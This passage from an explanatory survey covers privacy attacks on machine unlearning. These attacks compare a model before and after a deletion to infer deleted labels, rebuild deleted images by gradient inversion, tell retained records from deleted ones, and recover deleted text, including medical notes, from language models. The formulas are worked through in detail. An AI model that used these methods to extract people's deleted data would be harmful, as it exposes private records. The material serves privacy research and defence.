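Suppose the attacker knows Alice's features but not the answer that went with them. In a linear model, deletion moves the prediction for her away from the true answer, so the attacker can extrapolate in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues estimate the answer as

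ŷ + λ(ŷ − ŷ′),

where ŷ is the stale model's prediction, ŷ′ is the updated model's, and λ is a number that the attacker chooses (it has nothing to do with the ridge penalty). In the example, the predictions for the deleted record were 5.8 and 3. With λ = 3/7, the estimate is 5.8 + 3/7 × 2.8 = 7, the true answer. For least squares, the exact value of λ is (1 − h)/h, where h is the record's leverage, here 0.7. Most records in a large dataset have low leverage, so λ has to be large. The best single values were 17.5 for the house prices and 30 for diabetes, and they cut the squared error by about 70% compared with the better of the two models' own predictions. Gao and colleagues found these values using the true answers. They suggest that an attacker could estimate λ from a similar dataset.

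An attacker who knows nothing about the deleted record can still guess its label by finding the label whose probability fell most overall. Gao and colleagues measured the fall across many random inputs. Against logistic regression, this method gave the right label for 92.9% of deleted iris records, 97.3% of wine records and 86.6% of tumour records. The datasets had only 150 to 569 records, so each deletion had a noticeable effect on the whole model.

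The most complete recovery from outputs came from a *nearest-neighbour classifier*. This model keeps all its training records and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Each record therefore determines the answer for every input that is closer to it than to any other record. After a record is deleted, those inputs get the label of the next closest record, so an answer changes only if that label is different.

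For example, suppose there are three records on a number line: a cat at 2, a dog at 6 and a cat at 10. The stale model answers "dog" between 4 and 8. Once the owner deletes the dog, the updated model answers "cat" everywhere. The answers change between 4 and 8, and the middle of that region is 6, the deleted record's exact position. If the second cat had been at 12, the region would have run from 4 to 9 and its middle would have been 6.5, so the middle is only an estimate of where the deleted record was.

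With black-and-white images, the attacker sends both models a large collection of other images, keeps those whose label changed, and sets each pixel of the reconstruction to the colour that most of them have there. Gao and colleagues prove that, if every record has its own label and the attacker's images are random, each image kept is at least as likely to have the right colour at a given pixel as the wrong one. Take any image whose label changes and that has the wrong colour at some pixel. Correcting that pixel brings the image closer to the deleted record, so the corrected image's label changes too. Among all possible images whose label changes, at least as many therefore have the right colour at that pixel as the wrong one.

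When every label is unique, the attacker doesn't need the deletion, because the label alone marks out the record's region in the model from before the deletion. Comparing the two models becomes useful when many records share a label. Gao and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using 30 languages as the labels. They deleted 100 characters one at a time and counted 40 successful reconstructions, 35 of which the classifier assigned to the right language. Without the deletion, the same voting method produced no recognisable images and only one that the classifier assigned correctly. The attack uses only labels, not probabilities. This is an extreme case, though, because a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training data outright.

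An earlier attack of this kind targeted neural networks, but for records that an owner adds rather than deletes. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) queried a model with the same 100 inputs before and after updating it with one new record. For a ten-category model, this gives 1,000 differences in probability. They made 10,000 such updates to a shadow model and trained a network to infer the new record from the differences. The network identified the new record's label 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, where guessing would give 10%.

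Salem and colleagues also produced rough pictures of the new record. By squared pixel error, these beat a random picture with the right label by 22% on MNIST and 107% on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues found them not very close to the originals. Gao and colleagues think the method might work for deletions too. The signal would probably be weaker after full retraining, because Salem and colleagues updated the model by training it further on only the new record, which was therefore the sole cause of the change.

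### What two versions reveal about the people who stayed

The same two queries can also expose people who never requested a deletion, by indicating that their records are in the training data. The updated model is still trained on the retained records and tends to stay confident about them. Its answers change more for records that neither version was trained on, so a record whose answers barely change is more likely to be a retained one.

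Chen and colleagues tested this on the Insta-NY data after single deletions and found only a small effect, with AUCs below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack*, from December 2025, found a much larger one. Its attacker asks for the deletion of 5% of the training data and then tries to tell retained records from unseen ones. The attack computes a *confidence difference* for each candidate,

Δ = (updated model's confidence in the correct label) − (stale model's confidence in it).

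To learn which values of Δ are typical, the attacker then trains shadow models, collects Δ for retained and for unseen records, and fits a bell curve to each group. Before fitting the curves, they convert Δ to log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), because Δ lies between −1 and 1 and a bell curve has no limits. For each candidate, they divide the height of the retained curve at its converted Δ by the height of the unseen curve at the same point. If this *likelihood ratio* is above 1, the candidate fits the retained group better.

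Suppose both curves are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for retained records and 0.4 for unseen ones. A candidate with a Δ of 0.02 has a converted value of 0.04 and a ratio of about 6, so the attacker calls it retained. A candidate with a Δ of −0.2 has a converted value of about −0.41, which is about eight standard deviations from the centre of the retained curve, so the attacker calls it unseen.

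With a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and full retraining, the attack was right 93.9% of the time on an equal mix of retained and unseen images. The same test using only one model's confidence was right 84.2% of the time with the stale model and 85.8% with the updated one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack reached 82.1%, compared with 70.2% for the better single model. It also outperformed earlier attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate.

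The paper adds a theorem that comparing two models reveals more than examining one exactly when the change in behaviour differs statistically between retained and unseen records. One direction of the proof assumes much of what it is supposed to prove, that the change contains information a single answer lacks, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

Some of the CIFAR10 result may be due to the updated model's low accuracy rather than the deletion. The ResNet18's accuracy on new images fell from 81.3% to 67.1% after retraining, far more than one would expect from losing 5% of the training data. A less accurate updated model gives less stable answers for unseen images in particular, which makes those images easier to pick out. On SVHN, where accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, the attack was less accurate overall, but its advantage over using a single model was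 larger, at about 12 points compared with 8. So the second model seems to help even when retraining goes normally.

### Sorting records into deleted, retained and unseen

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, from May 2026, presents an attack called TC-UMIA that decides whether the model's owner deleted a candidate record, retained it or never had it. The model from before the deletion isn't enough to separate deleted records from retained ones, because it was trained on both, and a fully retrained model isn't enough to separate deleted records from unseen ones, because it was trained on neither.

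TC-UMIA uses only the two models' confidence in the correct label. For example, a retained record might have a confidence of 0.98 both before and after deletion, a deleted one 0.97 before and 0.40 after, and an unseen one 0.35 before and 0.38 after. The difference between the two confidences separates the deleted record from the others, but it is close to zero for both the retained and the unseen record. The sum separates those two, at 1.96 and 0.73. The attacker gives the difference and the sum to a small neural network trained on shadow models. Giving it the two original confidences works about as well, which is unsurprising because each pair determines the other.

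The paper compares TC-UMIA with an adapted version of the attack by Chen and colleagues and with two separate rounds of membership inference, one on each model. The separate rounds ignore how the models are related, and their combined results can even imply that a record joined the training data during the deletion. In the table, the target is a ResNet-18 and the owner deletes 2% of the records. The attack scores are micro F1 scores, which here equal the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 33%. The last column is the updated model's accuracy on new images.

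| Data and unlearning method | TC-UMIA | Chen and colleagues, adapted | Two separate rounds | Updated model on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, SISA | 95.6% | 80.9% | 71.0% | 8.4% |
| TinyImageNet, retraining | 92.5% | 86.4% | 83.3% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100, retraining | 80.0% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 31.1% |
| CINIC-10, retraining | 59.3% | 51.1% | 44.2% | 61.9% |

TC-UMIA scores highest in every row, but its best scores come from the models that generalise worst. The model on which it scored 95.6% classified 93.6% of its retained images correctly and only 8.4% of new ones. That model had done little more than memorise its training data, and few companies would want to deploy it. Against models with little overfitting before and after the deletion, TC-UMIA scored 37.5% on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CINIC-10, not far above guessing. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results on neural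 networks.

The paper also compares TC-UMIA with a one-model attack on retained records. After retraining on TinyImageNet, the one-model attack recognised 72.3% of them from the stale model and 86.4% from the updated one, while TC-UMIA recognised 94.6% using both. These figures don't account for false positives, so an attack that called every record retained would score 100%. When the researchers limited false positives to 5% on CIFAR-100, the share of retained records that TC-UMIA recognised fell from 95.7% to 44.3%.

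At the same 5% false-positive rate, the attack found 95.9% of the deleted records on TinyImageNet with SISA, 69.0% on CIFAR-100 with retraining and 32.0% on CINIC-10 with retraining. That false-positive rate is high for someone searching a long list of people, because deletions are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 people, of whom 10 had their records deleted. At the CINIC-10 rate, the attack would correctly flag about 3 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 50 others. At the TinyImageNet rate, it would correctly flag nearly all 10 but still wrongly flag about 50 others. A flag is more likely to be correct if the attacker already has a reason to suspect that particular person's record was deleted.

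## Can deleted images be rebuilt from two versions of a neural network?

Someone who has a neural network's parameters from before and after a deletion can sometimes rebuild the deleted image well enough to recognise it. The clearest results come from approximate unlearning of a single image, where the difference between the two versions contains little besides that image's gradient. Fully retraining the network or deleting many images at once usually makes reconstruction much harder.

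### Gradient inversion

The usual method is *gradient inversion*, a search for an image whose gradient matches a known gradient. Researchers developed it for the gradients that participants share in federated learning. In an attack on unlearning, the attacker estimates the deleted image's gradient by subtracting the model's parameters before deletion from its parameters afterward.

The attacker then feeds a trial image of random noise to the stale model and computes its gradient, which at first has little in common with the estimate. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the match, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat until the match stops improving. A common version of the search minimises

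−cos(g′, ĝ) + α TV(x′),

where x′ is the trial image, g′ is its gradient and ĝ is the estimated gradient. The first term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients with a minus sign. It ignores their overall size, so the attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate (the step size in training). TV, or *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it steers the search away from speckled images, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

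The estimate is exact if a single plain training step separates the two models, because that step is the gradient times the learning rate. In the earlier example of a model with one parameter, a step with a learning rate of 0.05 raised w from 3 to 3.8. Dividing the change of 0.8 by 0.05 gives 16, the size of the gradient. A second step on the same record raises w to 4.28, for a total change of 1.28. Dividing that by 0.05 and then by the two steps gives 12.8, which is only the average of the two gradients' sizes, 16 and 9.6.

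The retained images add a larger error. Networks train on small batches of images, and each step follows the average gradient of one batch. If the owner retrains without one image, the parameters end up slightly different after the first batch that lacks it. The retained images then produce slightly different gradients in every later batch, and these differences build up. Randomness in training adds further differences. For linear models, Bertran and colleagues correct for the retained records with the Hessian, but a network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries.

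### The first attack on unlearning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, were the first to use gradient inversion against unlearning in neural networks. Their attacker is a company that hosts a model for its developer and so receives the parameters of both versions. It knows neither the training data nor the unlearning method. They assume the attacker knows the deleted image's label, since it could infer the label from the gradient or try every possible one. Results were similar when the attack also had to recover the label.

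The published formula for the attack subtracts the updated parameters from the old ones, which gives the gradient the wrong sign. *UnlearnShield* (2026), a paper on defending against the attack, subtracts them in the correct order.

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues used a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 for the larger photographs of STL-10. They trained each network on 80% of the data, which represented public data, then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) for one pass over the remaining 20%, which represented the owner's private data. All the deleted images came from the private part.

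This setup helps the attacker. For exact unlearning, the owner repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained network without the deleted image. This is genuine retraining because the pretrained network had never seen the image, but both versions start from that network and are only a short training run away from it. For approximate unlearning, the owner computed the deleted image's gradient at the pretrained network and added a multiple of it to the stale parameters, so the two models differ by exactly a multiple of that gradient. The only mismatch is that the attacker computes the trial gradients at the stale model, which is one short pass away from the pretrained one.

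Hu and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. Pixel error is the typical difference between matching pixels, as a fraction of the full brightness range. *PSNR*, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the same error in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of 10% of the range, and 10 dB means about 32%. *LPIPS* uses a network trained on photographs to estimate how different two images look to people, and lower is better. Hu and colleagues consider reconstructions blurred from an LPIPS of 0.5, although they could still make out a cat in an image that scored 0.556.

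After approximate unlearning of one image, the reconstructions were detailed enough to identify the main object on all three datasets, but after retraining they were not. Fine-tuning for two or three passes instead of one made the reconstructions somewhat worse, especially after retraining.

Retraining gave much less protection when the private dataset had only 4, 8 or 16 images. Some objects then became recognisable, including a deer. In one set of eight images, the average LPIPS was 0.339 after retraining and 0.319 after approximate unlearning, and the best reconstruction after retraining was nearly perfect, at 0.024. (The reported pixel errors seem to be swapped between the two methods, because they contradict the PSNR values, but the averages are close either way.)

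The batch size probably explains this result. With batches of 128, one pass over eight images is a single training step. The difference between the two models is then proportional to the deleted image's gradient minus the average gradient of the retained images, and no later steps add to the error. A pass over the 10,000 private images of CIFAR-10 takes about 80 steps.

Deleting several images at once also makes the search harder, because the attacker sees only their combined gradient and must divide it among several trial images. Hu and colleagues picked out five readable reconstructions from an approximate update that removed 128 CIFAR-10 images, including one recognisable from the cat's eye it shows. When 8, 16 or 32 images were deleted from CIFAR-100, only a few reconstructions came out well.

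### Inferring the label from outputs

The second attack by Hu and colleagues requires only the probabilities the two versions return. Gao and colleagues had already inferred labels by checking which label's probability fell most across random inputs. Hu and colleagues instead use specially designed inputs called *probes*.

The attacker has to prepare the probes while the stale model is still online. Each probe starts as random noise, and the attacker adjusts it through repeated queries until the stale model assigns it to a chosen category with more than 99.9% confidence. After the deletion, the attacker sends the same probes to the updated model and picks the category for which the model's confidence fell the most.

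Hu and colleagues tested this on STL-10 with 512 private images (about 50 per category) and ten probes per category. They deleted images from one category at a time and counted how many of the ten categories the attack identified correctly.

| Share of the category deleted | After approximate unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
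| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The attack's score of 3 correct out of 10 is even weaker than it looks, because it gave the same answer for six of the ten categories, which made one correct answer almost guaranteed. With five probes per category, it got 1 out of 10 right, which is what guessing would achieve.

When the owner deleted images from three categories, the attack correctly identified two of them. In a second test, it identified four out of five. Guessing would identify about one of three and two or three of five, so these single trials are only mild evidence. The smallest deletion in these tests was about five images, so the tests don't show whether the attack would work for one person's photograph.

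### Later attacks

Three later attacks use different information or a different kind of search. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an update that involves retained images as well as the deleted one. *DRAGD* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradients that a participant in federated learning sends before and after a deletion. *ReTrace* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

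| Attack | What the attacker has | Images deleted at once | How the model was updated | Measures of similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, image recovery | Both sets of parameters, usually the label | 1 in the main tests, up to 128 | One gradient added back, or repeated fine-tuning | Pixel error, PSNR, LPIPS |
| Maheri and colleagues | Both sets of parameters, the label, the unlearning method, 100 training images | 1 | Approximate update | Pixel error, PSNR, LPIPS, SSIM |
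| Ju and colleagues | Parameters and a participant's gradients from before and after, the number of deleted images, sometimes public images | 12 of 16 in the main MNIST test | Simulated by recomputing gradients on the retained images | Pixel error, PSNR, SSIM |
| *ReTrace* | Both models or only their outputs, similar public images, an image generator | A whole category | Approximate update in the main tests, also retraining | Pixel error, success rate, comparison of whole sets of images |

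*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1.

### Filtering out the retained images

Many approximate methods do more than raise the loss on the deleted image. They also lower the loss on some retained images, so that the model stays accurate. The change in the parameters is then roughly

η(αg_f − g_r),

where g_f is the gradient of the deleted image, g_r is the average gradient of the retained images, η is the step size and α is the weight on the deleted image. An attacker who matches this whole change is searching for one image that explains the effects of several.

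Maheri and colleagues first try to remove g_r. Their attacker computes the gradients of 100 training images in both the stale and updated models, then finds the main directions of each set. The retained images should produce similar directions in both models, while the deleted image's directions should be prominent only in the stale one. The attacker therefore removes the part of the change that lies along the updated model's main directions, then keeps only the part of the remainder that lies along the stale model's main directions.

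Suppose a model has two parameters, the retained gradients all point along the first, and the parameters change by (−5, 2). Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 2). If the deleted image's gradient was proportional to (0, 1), the attacker now has its exact direction. If it was proportional to (1, 2), the filter has also removed part of the deleted image's gradient.

In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack targeted a ResNet-18 and searched only images that a pretrained image generator can produce. Filtering raised the average PSNR over 100 deleted images from 8.28 to 10.74 dB, which reduces the typical pixel error from about 39% to 29% of the brightness range. The average SSIM rose from 0.098 to 0.117. Even with filtering, the reconstructions are still far from the originals.

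In *DRAUN*, Lamri, Alam and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in federated learning, where a participant performs the unlearning and the server sees only the resulting parameters. They applied the attack by Hu and colleagues directly to these updates on four image datasets and recovered nothing meaningful. Their own attack searches for a deleted and a retained image together. It simulates the participant's update with and without the retained image, and uses whichever fits the real update better. The server doesn't need to know the unlearning method, but they assume it knows the labels and the number of deleted images.

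### Comparing a participant's gradients

Ju and colleagues also study a curious server in federated learning. In their main test on MNIST, a participant sends a gradient averaged over 16 images, deletes 12 of them, and then sends a gradient averaged over the remaining 4. If both gradients came from the same model, the server could multiply the first by 16 and the second by 4, then subtract to get the total gradient of the deleted images. But the model changes between the two, so the gradients of the 4 retained images also change and don't cancel.

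The attack first rebuilds the 4 retained images from the second gradient. The server then returns to the old model, holds those 4 images fixed, and searches for 12 more that, combined with them, reproduce the first gradient. An enhanced version, DRAGDP, starts the search for the deleted images from public images instead of noise.

On MNIST, the basic attack reconstructed the deleted digits with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, where higher means closer to the original) of 18.3 dB, compared with 7.2 dB for ordinary gradient inversion on all 16 images at once. DRAGDP reached 24.9 dB. On photographs of faces, the basic attack failed to produce usable images, while DRAGDP reached 21.4 dB. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the basic attack reached only 13.3 dB, compared with 10.4 dB for ordinary inversion.

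These scores come from small tests and vary widely. Across three comparisons on MNIST, the basic attack scored between 18.3 and 29.6 dB. Ju and colleagues simulated the deletion by recomputing gradients on the retained images, so the results are weak evidence about a model retrained over many rounds. The retained digits came out almost perfectly, at 47.3 dB, so the participant's remaining images were more exposed than the deleted ones. Much of the leak therefore comes from sharing gradients for so few images in the first place.

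### Searching with reinforcement learning

According to Papernotes' summary, *ReTrace* trains a program to adjust the input to an image generator, and the program scores higher the more the stale and updated models disagree about the resulting image. An attacker who sees only outputs measures disagreement by the distance between the two models' output probabilities. An attacker with the parameters can also compare how each model's loss responds to changes in the pixels, though *ReTrace* doesn't try to match a gradient of the parameters. After training the program, the attacker generates many images and keeps those with the highest scores.

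The paper reports that, with full access to both models, the attack recovered up to 73.1% of individual images for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 after an approximate update. With access only to the models' outputs, the rate was 55.9%. In the same comparison, the attack by Hu and colleagues reached 59.5% and that of Bertran and colleagues reached 43.0%. Neither was designed for this task, since the first works best on single deletions and the second targets linear models.

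The pixel errors are much less impressive than the success rate, which depends on what counts as a success. On CIFAR-100, the average squared error between a reconstruction and its target was 0.17, while images from the same category differed from each other by 0.16. The figures were 0.16 and 0.13 on Food-101, a set of food photographs, and 0.19 and 0.13 on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. By this measure, another image from the same category would have been at least as good a reconstruction, on average. A blurred average of the whole category would have had about half the error of a randomly chosen member.

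### An individual image or a typical one

A reconstruction can resemble a deleted image because it contains details of that image, or because it looks like a typical member of the image's category, called a *class prototype*. A prototype of a horse reveals almost nothing about a particular photograph of a horse. But in a face recognition model where each category is one person, even a prototype can show what that person looks like.

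The images rebuilt by *ReTrace* look more like prototypes of the deleted category than copies of individual photographs. When the owner deletes a whole category, the two models give different outputs for almost every image in it, including images that were never in the training data. A large difference therefore shows that an image belongs to the deleted category, but not that it was one of the deleted photographs. The attack may be more useful for learning what the category looked like overall. Papernotes reports an FID score on CIFAR-100 of 99.1 with full access to the models and 125.3 with access only to their outputs. FID measures how much two sets of images differ, so lower is better.

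The strongest evidence that an individual image can be recovered comes from Hu and colleagues' single-image tests with approximate unlearning. Their attacker has no public images and no generator, so the details in the reconstruction must come from the two models, whose difference is a multiple of one image's gradient. Hu and colleagues also report close reconstructions of chest X-rays and of rows of credit data with 24 values each. The credit data is more convincing because most chest X-rays look alike.

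Generators and public images make it harder to tell where a reconstruction's details came from. In *WARP*, the generator and the known label alone can produce a plausible image of the right category. When Maheri and colleagues applied their defence, which disguises the change in the parameters, the search still produced images of the right category, but the PSNR fell from 10.74 to 7.38 dB. The undefended update therefore provided some information about the deleted image. The filter probably limits how much, because it keeps only directions that appear in the gradients of 100 other images. Similarly, the DRAGDP faces started as public photographs, and Ju and colleagues do not report how closely those photographs already resembled the deleted ones.

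A classifier's output can't show whether a deleted image has been rebuilt either. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* describes images, reconstructed from a single model, that the model classifies as typical of their category but people can't recognise. A better test would compare each reconstruction with the deleted image and with many others from the same category, and count how often the deleted one is closest.

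An attacker who sees only the models' outputs has a much weaker way to reconstruct an individual image. Hu and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could train a model to imitate each version's outputs, then subtract one imitation's parameters from the other's. They expect this to work less well because errors in the imitations would distort the difference.

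## Can deleted text be recovered from two versions of a language model?

Someone who has copies of a language model from before and after a deletion can often recover deleted text, sometimes word for word. Some attacks work only if the attacker knows how the passage begins. *TRACE* describes an attack that doesn't need the beginning and that recovered most of the deleted texts in the paper's main tests. However, the models in those tests had trained on every text several times, which makes text much easier to recover.

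### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the start of a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on a passage raises the probability of each token in the passage, given the tokens before it.

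Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole passage. The product shrinks with every token, so a long passage has a lower probability than a short one even if the model predicts both equally well. *Perplexity* corrects for length. A passage of n tokens with probability p has a perplexity of p^(−1/n). For example, if a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if there were four equally likely tokens each time.

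A text can have a low perplexity because the model has memorised it or just because the text is ordinary. A second version of the model helps to distinguish these cases. An ordinary sentence has a low perplexity in both versions, while a deleted sentence that the stale model had memorised has a higher perplexity in the updated model than in the stale one.

### Gradient inversion for text

Gradient inversion doesn't work directly for text because an attacker can't adjust a token in small steps, the way they can adjust a pixel. There is nothing halfway between the tokens "cat" and "dog". Trying every possible text isn't feasible either, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows 10²⁰ different five-token passages.

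Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, avoided this problem by searching for embeddings instead of tokens. A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers. The attacker fills each position of a trial text with random numbers, then adjusts them in the same way as pixels. To keep the search close to real tokens, the attacker requires the lists to have about the same average size as real embeddings and each number to stay within the range that real embeddings cover. Finally, the attacker converts each list into a token.

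The researchers tested the attack on two models of similar size, Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B. They fine-tuned both as classifiers that read an online comment and guess whether its author is young or old, or has a high or low income. AI agents based on GPT-4 wrote the comments. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 comments, then used approximate unlearning to remove one. The attacker knew the unlearning method but not the removed comment or its label.

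Across four unlearning methods, the attack on Pythia recovered 66% to 82% of the deleted comment's words and 32% to 67% of its pairs of neighbouring words. On OPT, it recovered 15% to 47% of the words and 2% to 22% of the pairs. It isn't clear why the two models differ so much. An attacker could still use the OPT results to learn what a comment was about, but would struggle to work out what it said.

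These models were classifiers, so each text came with a label. *TRACE* argues that the same search struggles to converge for models that generate text, because there is no label to guide it. The paper also adapted FILM, an older method for recovering text from gradients in federated learning, to work with two versions of the language model LLaMA2-7B. FILM fully recovered 1.25% of deleted samples from one dataset and 10% from another after gradient ascent, the unlearning method that reverses training on the deleted text. The more successful attacks on generative models rely mainly on changes in token probabilities.

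### Phrases whose probability changed

An attacker who already has a text can check whether its probability changed after the deletion. Du and colleagues tested this on their classifiers by flagging the comments whose scores changed most between the two versions. With the usual loss as the score, an attacker judging 64 comments after full retraining could identify about 28 correctly while making one mistake. With their other two scores, the attacker identified fewer than five after retraining, and every approximate unlearning method left the comments more exposed than retraining did. Their conclusion that retraining leaves deleted texts more exposed to this attack than approximate unlearning does therefore holds only for the usual loss.

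Finding an unknown phrase is harder, because the attacker doesn't know which text to check. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) were the first to study this systematically, in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They looked at text that an owner adds to or removes from the training data, and named deletion requests under European law as one situation where the attack could apply. In the main experiments, they trained two models from scratch, one with some private messages and one without. Their results therefore also apply to deletion by full retraining, where the model trained with the messages is the one from before the deletion.

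The attacker ranks phrases by a *differential score*. For each token in a phrase, the attacker subtracts its probability in the updated model, trained without the messages, from its probability in the stale model, trained with them, then adds up the differences. Suppose the stale model gives the three tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the updated model gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The differences are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, so the score is 1. A variant divides each difference by the updated model's probability, which gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. It is more robust to the random variation between two training runs.

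The attacker uses *beam search* to find high-scoring phrases. They start with single tokens, extend each one with every token in the vocabulary, keep the highest-scoring extensions and discard the rest. They repeat this to build longer phrases without trying every possible one. However, the search can discard a phrase early because its first few tokens score poorly, even if the rest would have scored very highly.

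In one experiment, the base data was 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and the private data was messages from an online discussion group about Middle Eastern politics. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the messages and never in the comments. When the attacker started the search with "Turkey", the phrase came second in the results. It was not in the top 10,000 results of an equivalent search that used only the model trained on the messages.

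Without the first word, even the search with both models missed the phrase. For rarer phrases, the attacker had to supply more of the beginning. "Israel allows freedom of religion" appeared three times and ranked first only when the attacker supplied all but the last word. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands" appeared twice, and when the attacker supplied its first four words, more than 3,000 other endings still scored higher. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues say the obstacle is common words such as "the". Both models predict these words about equally well, so the words add little to the score and the search tends to drop them.

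Phrases made of rare words were much easier to find. The researchers inserted invented five-token sentences into the Reddit data. The highest possible score was 5. With five copies, a sentence made of rare words scored 2.83, and the search found it without being given its beginning. "NASA used deadly carbon devices", which mixes common and rare words, scored only 0.23 with five copies and needed 50 to reach 3.04.

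The search also returned phrases that don't appear in the private messages, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", which scored highly. Another, "Saudi troops surrounded village", differs by one word from a real phrase, "our troops surrounded village". These results reveal the topic of the messages, but an attacker who took them literally would believe something false.

### Continuing a passage from its beginning

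Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, use the same kind of change in probability to write the rest of a deleted passage. Their attacker knows how the passage begins and can get token probabilities from both models. For each possible next token, the attacker calculates

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old is the token's probability in the stale model, p_new is its probability in the updated model, and w is a number that the attacker chooses. They scale the resulting values of q to add up to 1, pick the next token from them, add it to the text and repeat.

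The formula gives the updated model's probabilities when w is 0 and the stale model's when w is 1. The attack sets w above 1, often to 2, which exaggerates the difference between the two models. The stale model has usually seen the deleted passage only a few times, so it gives the passage a higher probability but doesn't always reproduce it. The updated model shows what the predictions would be without that passage. Exaggerating the difference therefore roughly imitates a model that had trained on the deleted text for longer.

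Suppose a deleted record says "Alice is allergic to penicillin", and the attacker knows every word but the last. For simplicity, suppose also that only two tokens could complete the sentence.

| Next token | Stale model | Updated model | Attack with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nuts" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "penicillin" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When w is 2, the formula squares the stale probability and divides the result by the updated one. This gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4 for "nuts" and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 for "penicillin", or 0.2 and 0.8 after scaling them to sum to 1. Either model alone would have answered "nuts", because nut allergies are more common in the rest of the data. The attack picks "penicillin" because its probability fell by three quarters when the record was deleted. Any w above about 1.23 would give the same answer.

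The formula becomes unreliable for tokens to which both models assign almost no probability. If the probability of a nonsense word fell from one in a million to one in ten trillion, its value before scaling would be 10, well above the 1.6 for "penicillin". The attacker therefore first removes every token to which the stale model assigns too low a probability. A cutoff between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand generally worked best, since a stricter one can also remove tokens needed for the attack.

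Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on a full dataset to make the stale model. For exact unlearning, they fine-tuned the same pretrained model again, leaving out the deleted texts, which were usually a tenth of the data. The datasets were BBC news articles (MUSE), questions and answers about invented authors (TOFU), and 1,000 medical notes written by an AI model. The table gives the share of deleted texts whose unknown part the attacker fully recovered.

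| Data and model | What the attacker knows | Stale model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | First half of the sentence | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | First half of the sentence | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | The question | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Mixtral-8x7B | The question | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Medical notes | Name, date of birth, date of visit | 14% | 21% |

A recovery counts as complete if the output contains every word of the true text in the right order. This measure, *ROUGE-L recall* with a threshold of 1, doesn't penalize extra words, so "He never pleaded guilty" would count as a complete recovery of "He pleaded guilty".

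The updated model alone reproduced 0.5% of the deleted answers on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and none of the medical notes, so there is little sign that it still contained the deleted text. But it helped the attacker identify which of the stale model's predictions came from that text. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, using both models more than doubled the number of complete recoveries compared with using the stale model alone.

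An attacker with only the stale Llama2-7B model recovered 38.4% of the deleted texts. Having the updated model as well raised this by 5.4 percentage points, so keeping the updated model secret while the stale one circulated would have prevented only a small part of the leak.

The medical notes are the most worrying case because the attacker starts with details that a colleague or relative might know and recovers the patient's symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. Assuming that an attacker knows half of a news sentence is a much stronger assumption. However, the researchers trained the model on the notes for 11 *epochs*, or complete passes through the data, compared with three for Phi-1.5 on the other datasets. They say they did this because the notes are long and have a complex structure, but the extra training also gave the model more opportunity to memorise them.

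An attacker can combine the comparison with other ways of extracting text. ETHICIST, a method that works on a single model, tunes an artificial prompt to make the model more likely to repeat its training data. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it raised complete recoveries from the stale model only from 7.0% to 7.3%, even though the attacker could tune the prompt on half of the retained data. Adding it to the comparison raised complete recoveries from 12.0% to 15.3%.

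### Recovering text without a known beginning

The attack in *TRACE*, from October 2026, doesn't need any part of the deleted text. The main version requires the model's parameters from before and after deletion, although a weaker version works with token probabilities alone. The attacker first works out which tokens the deleted texts contained, then searches for their order.

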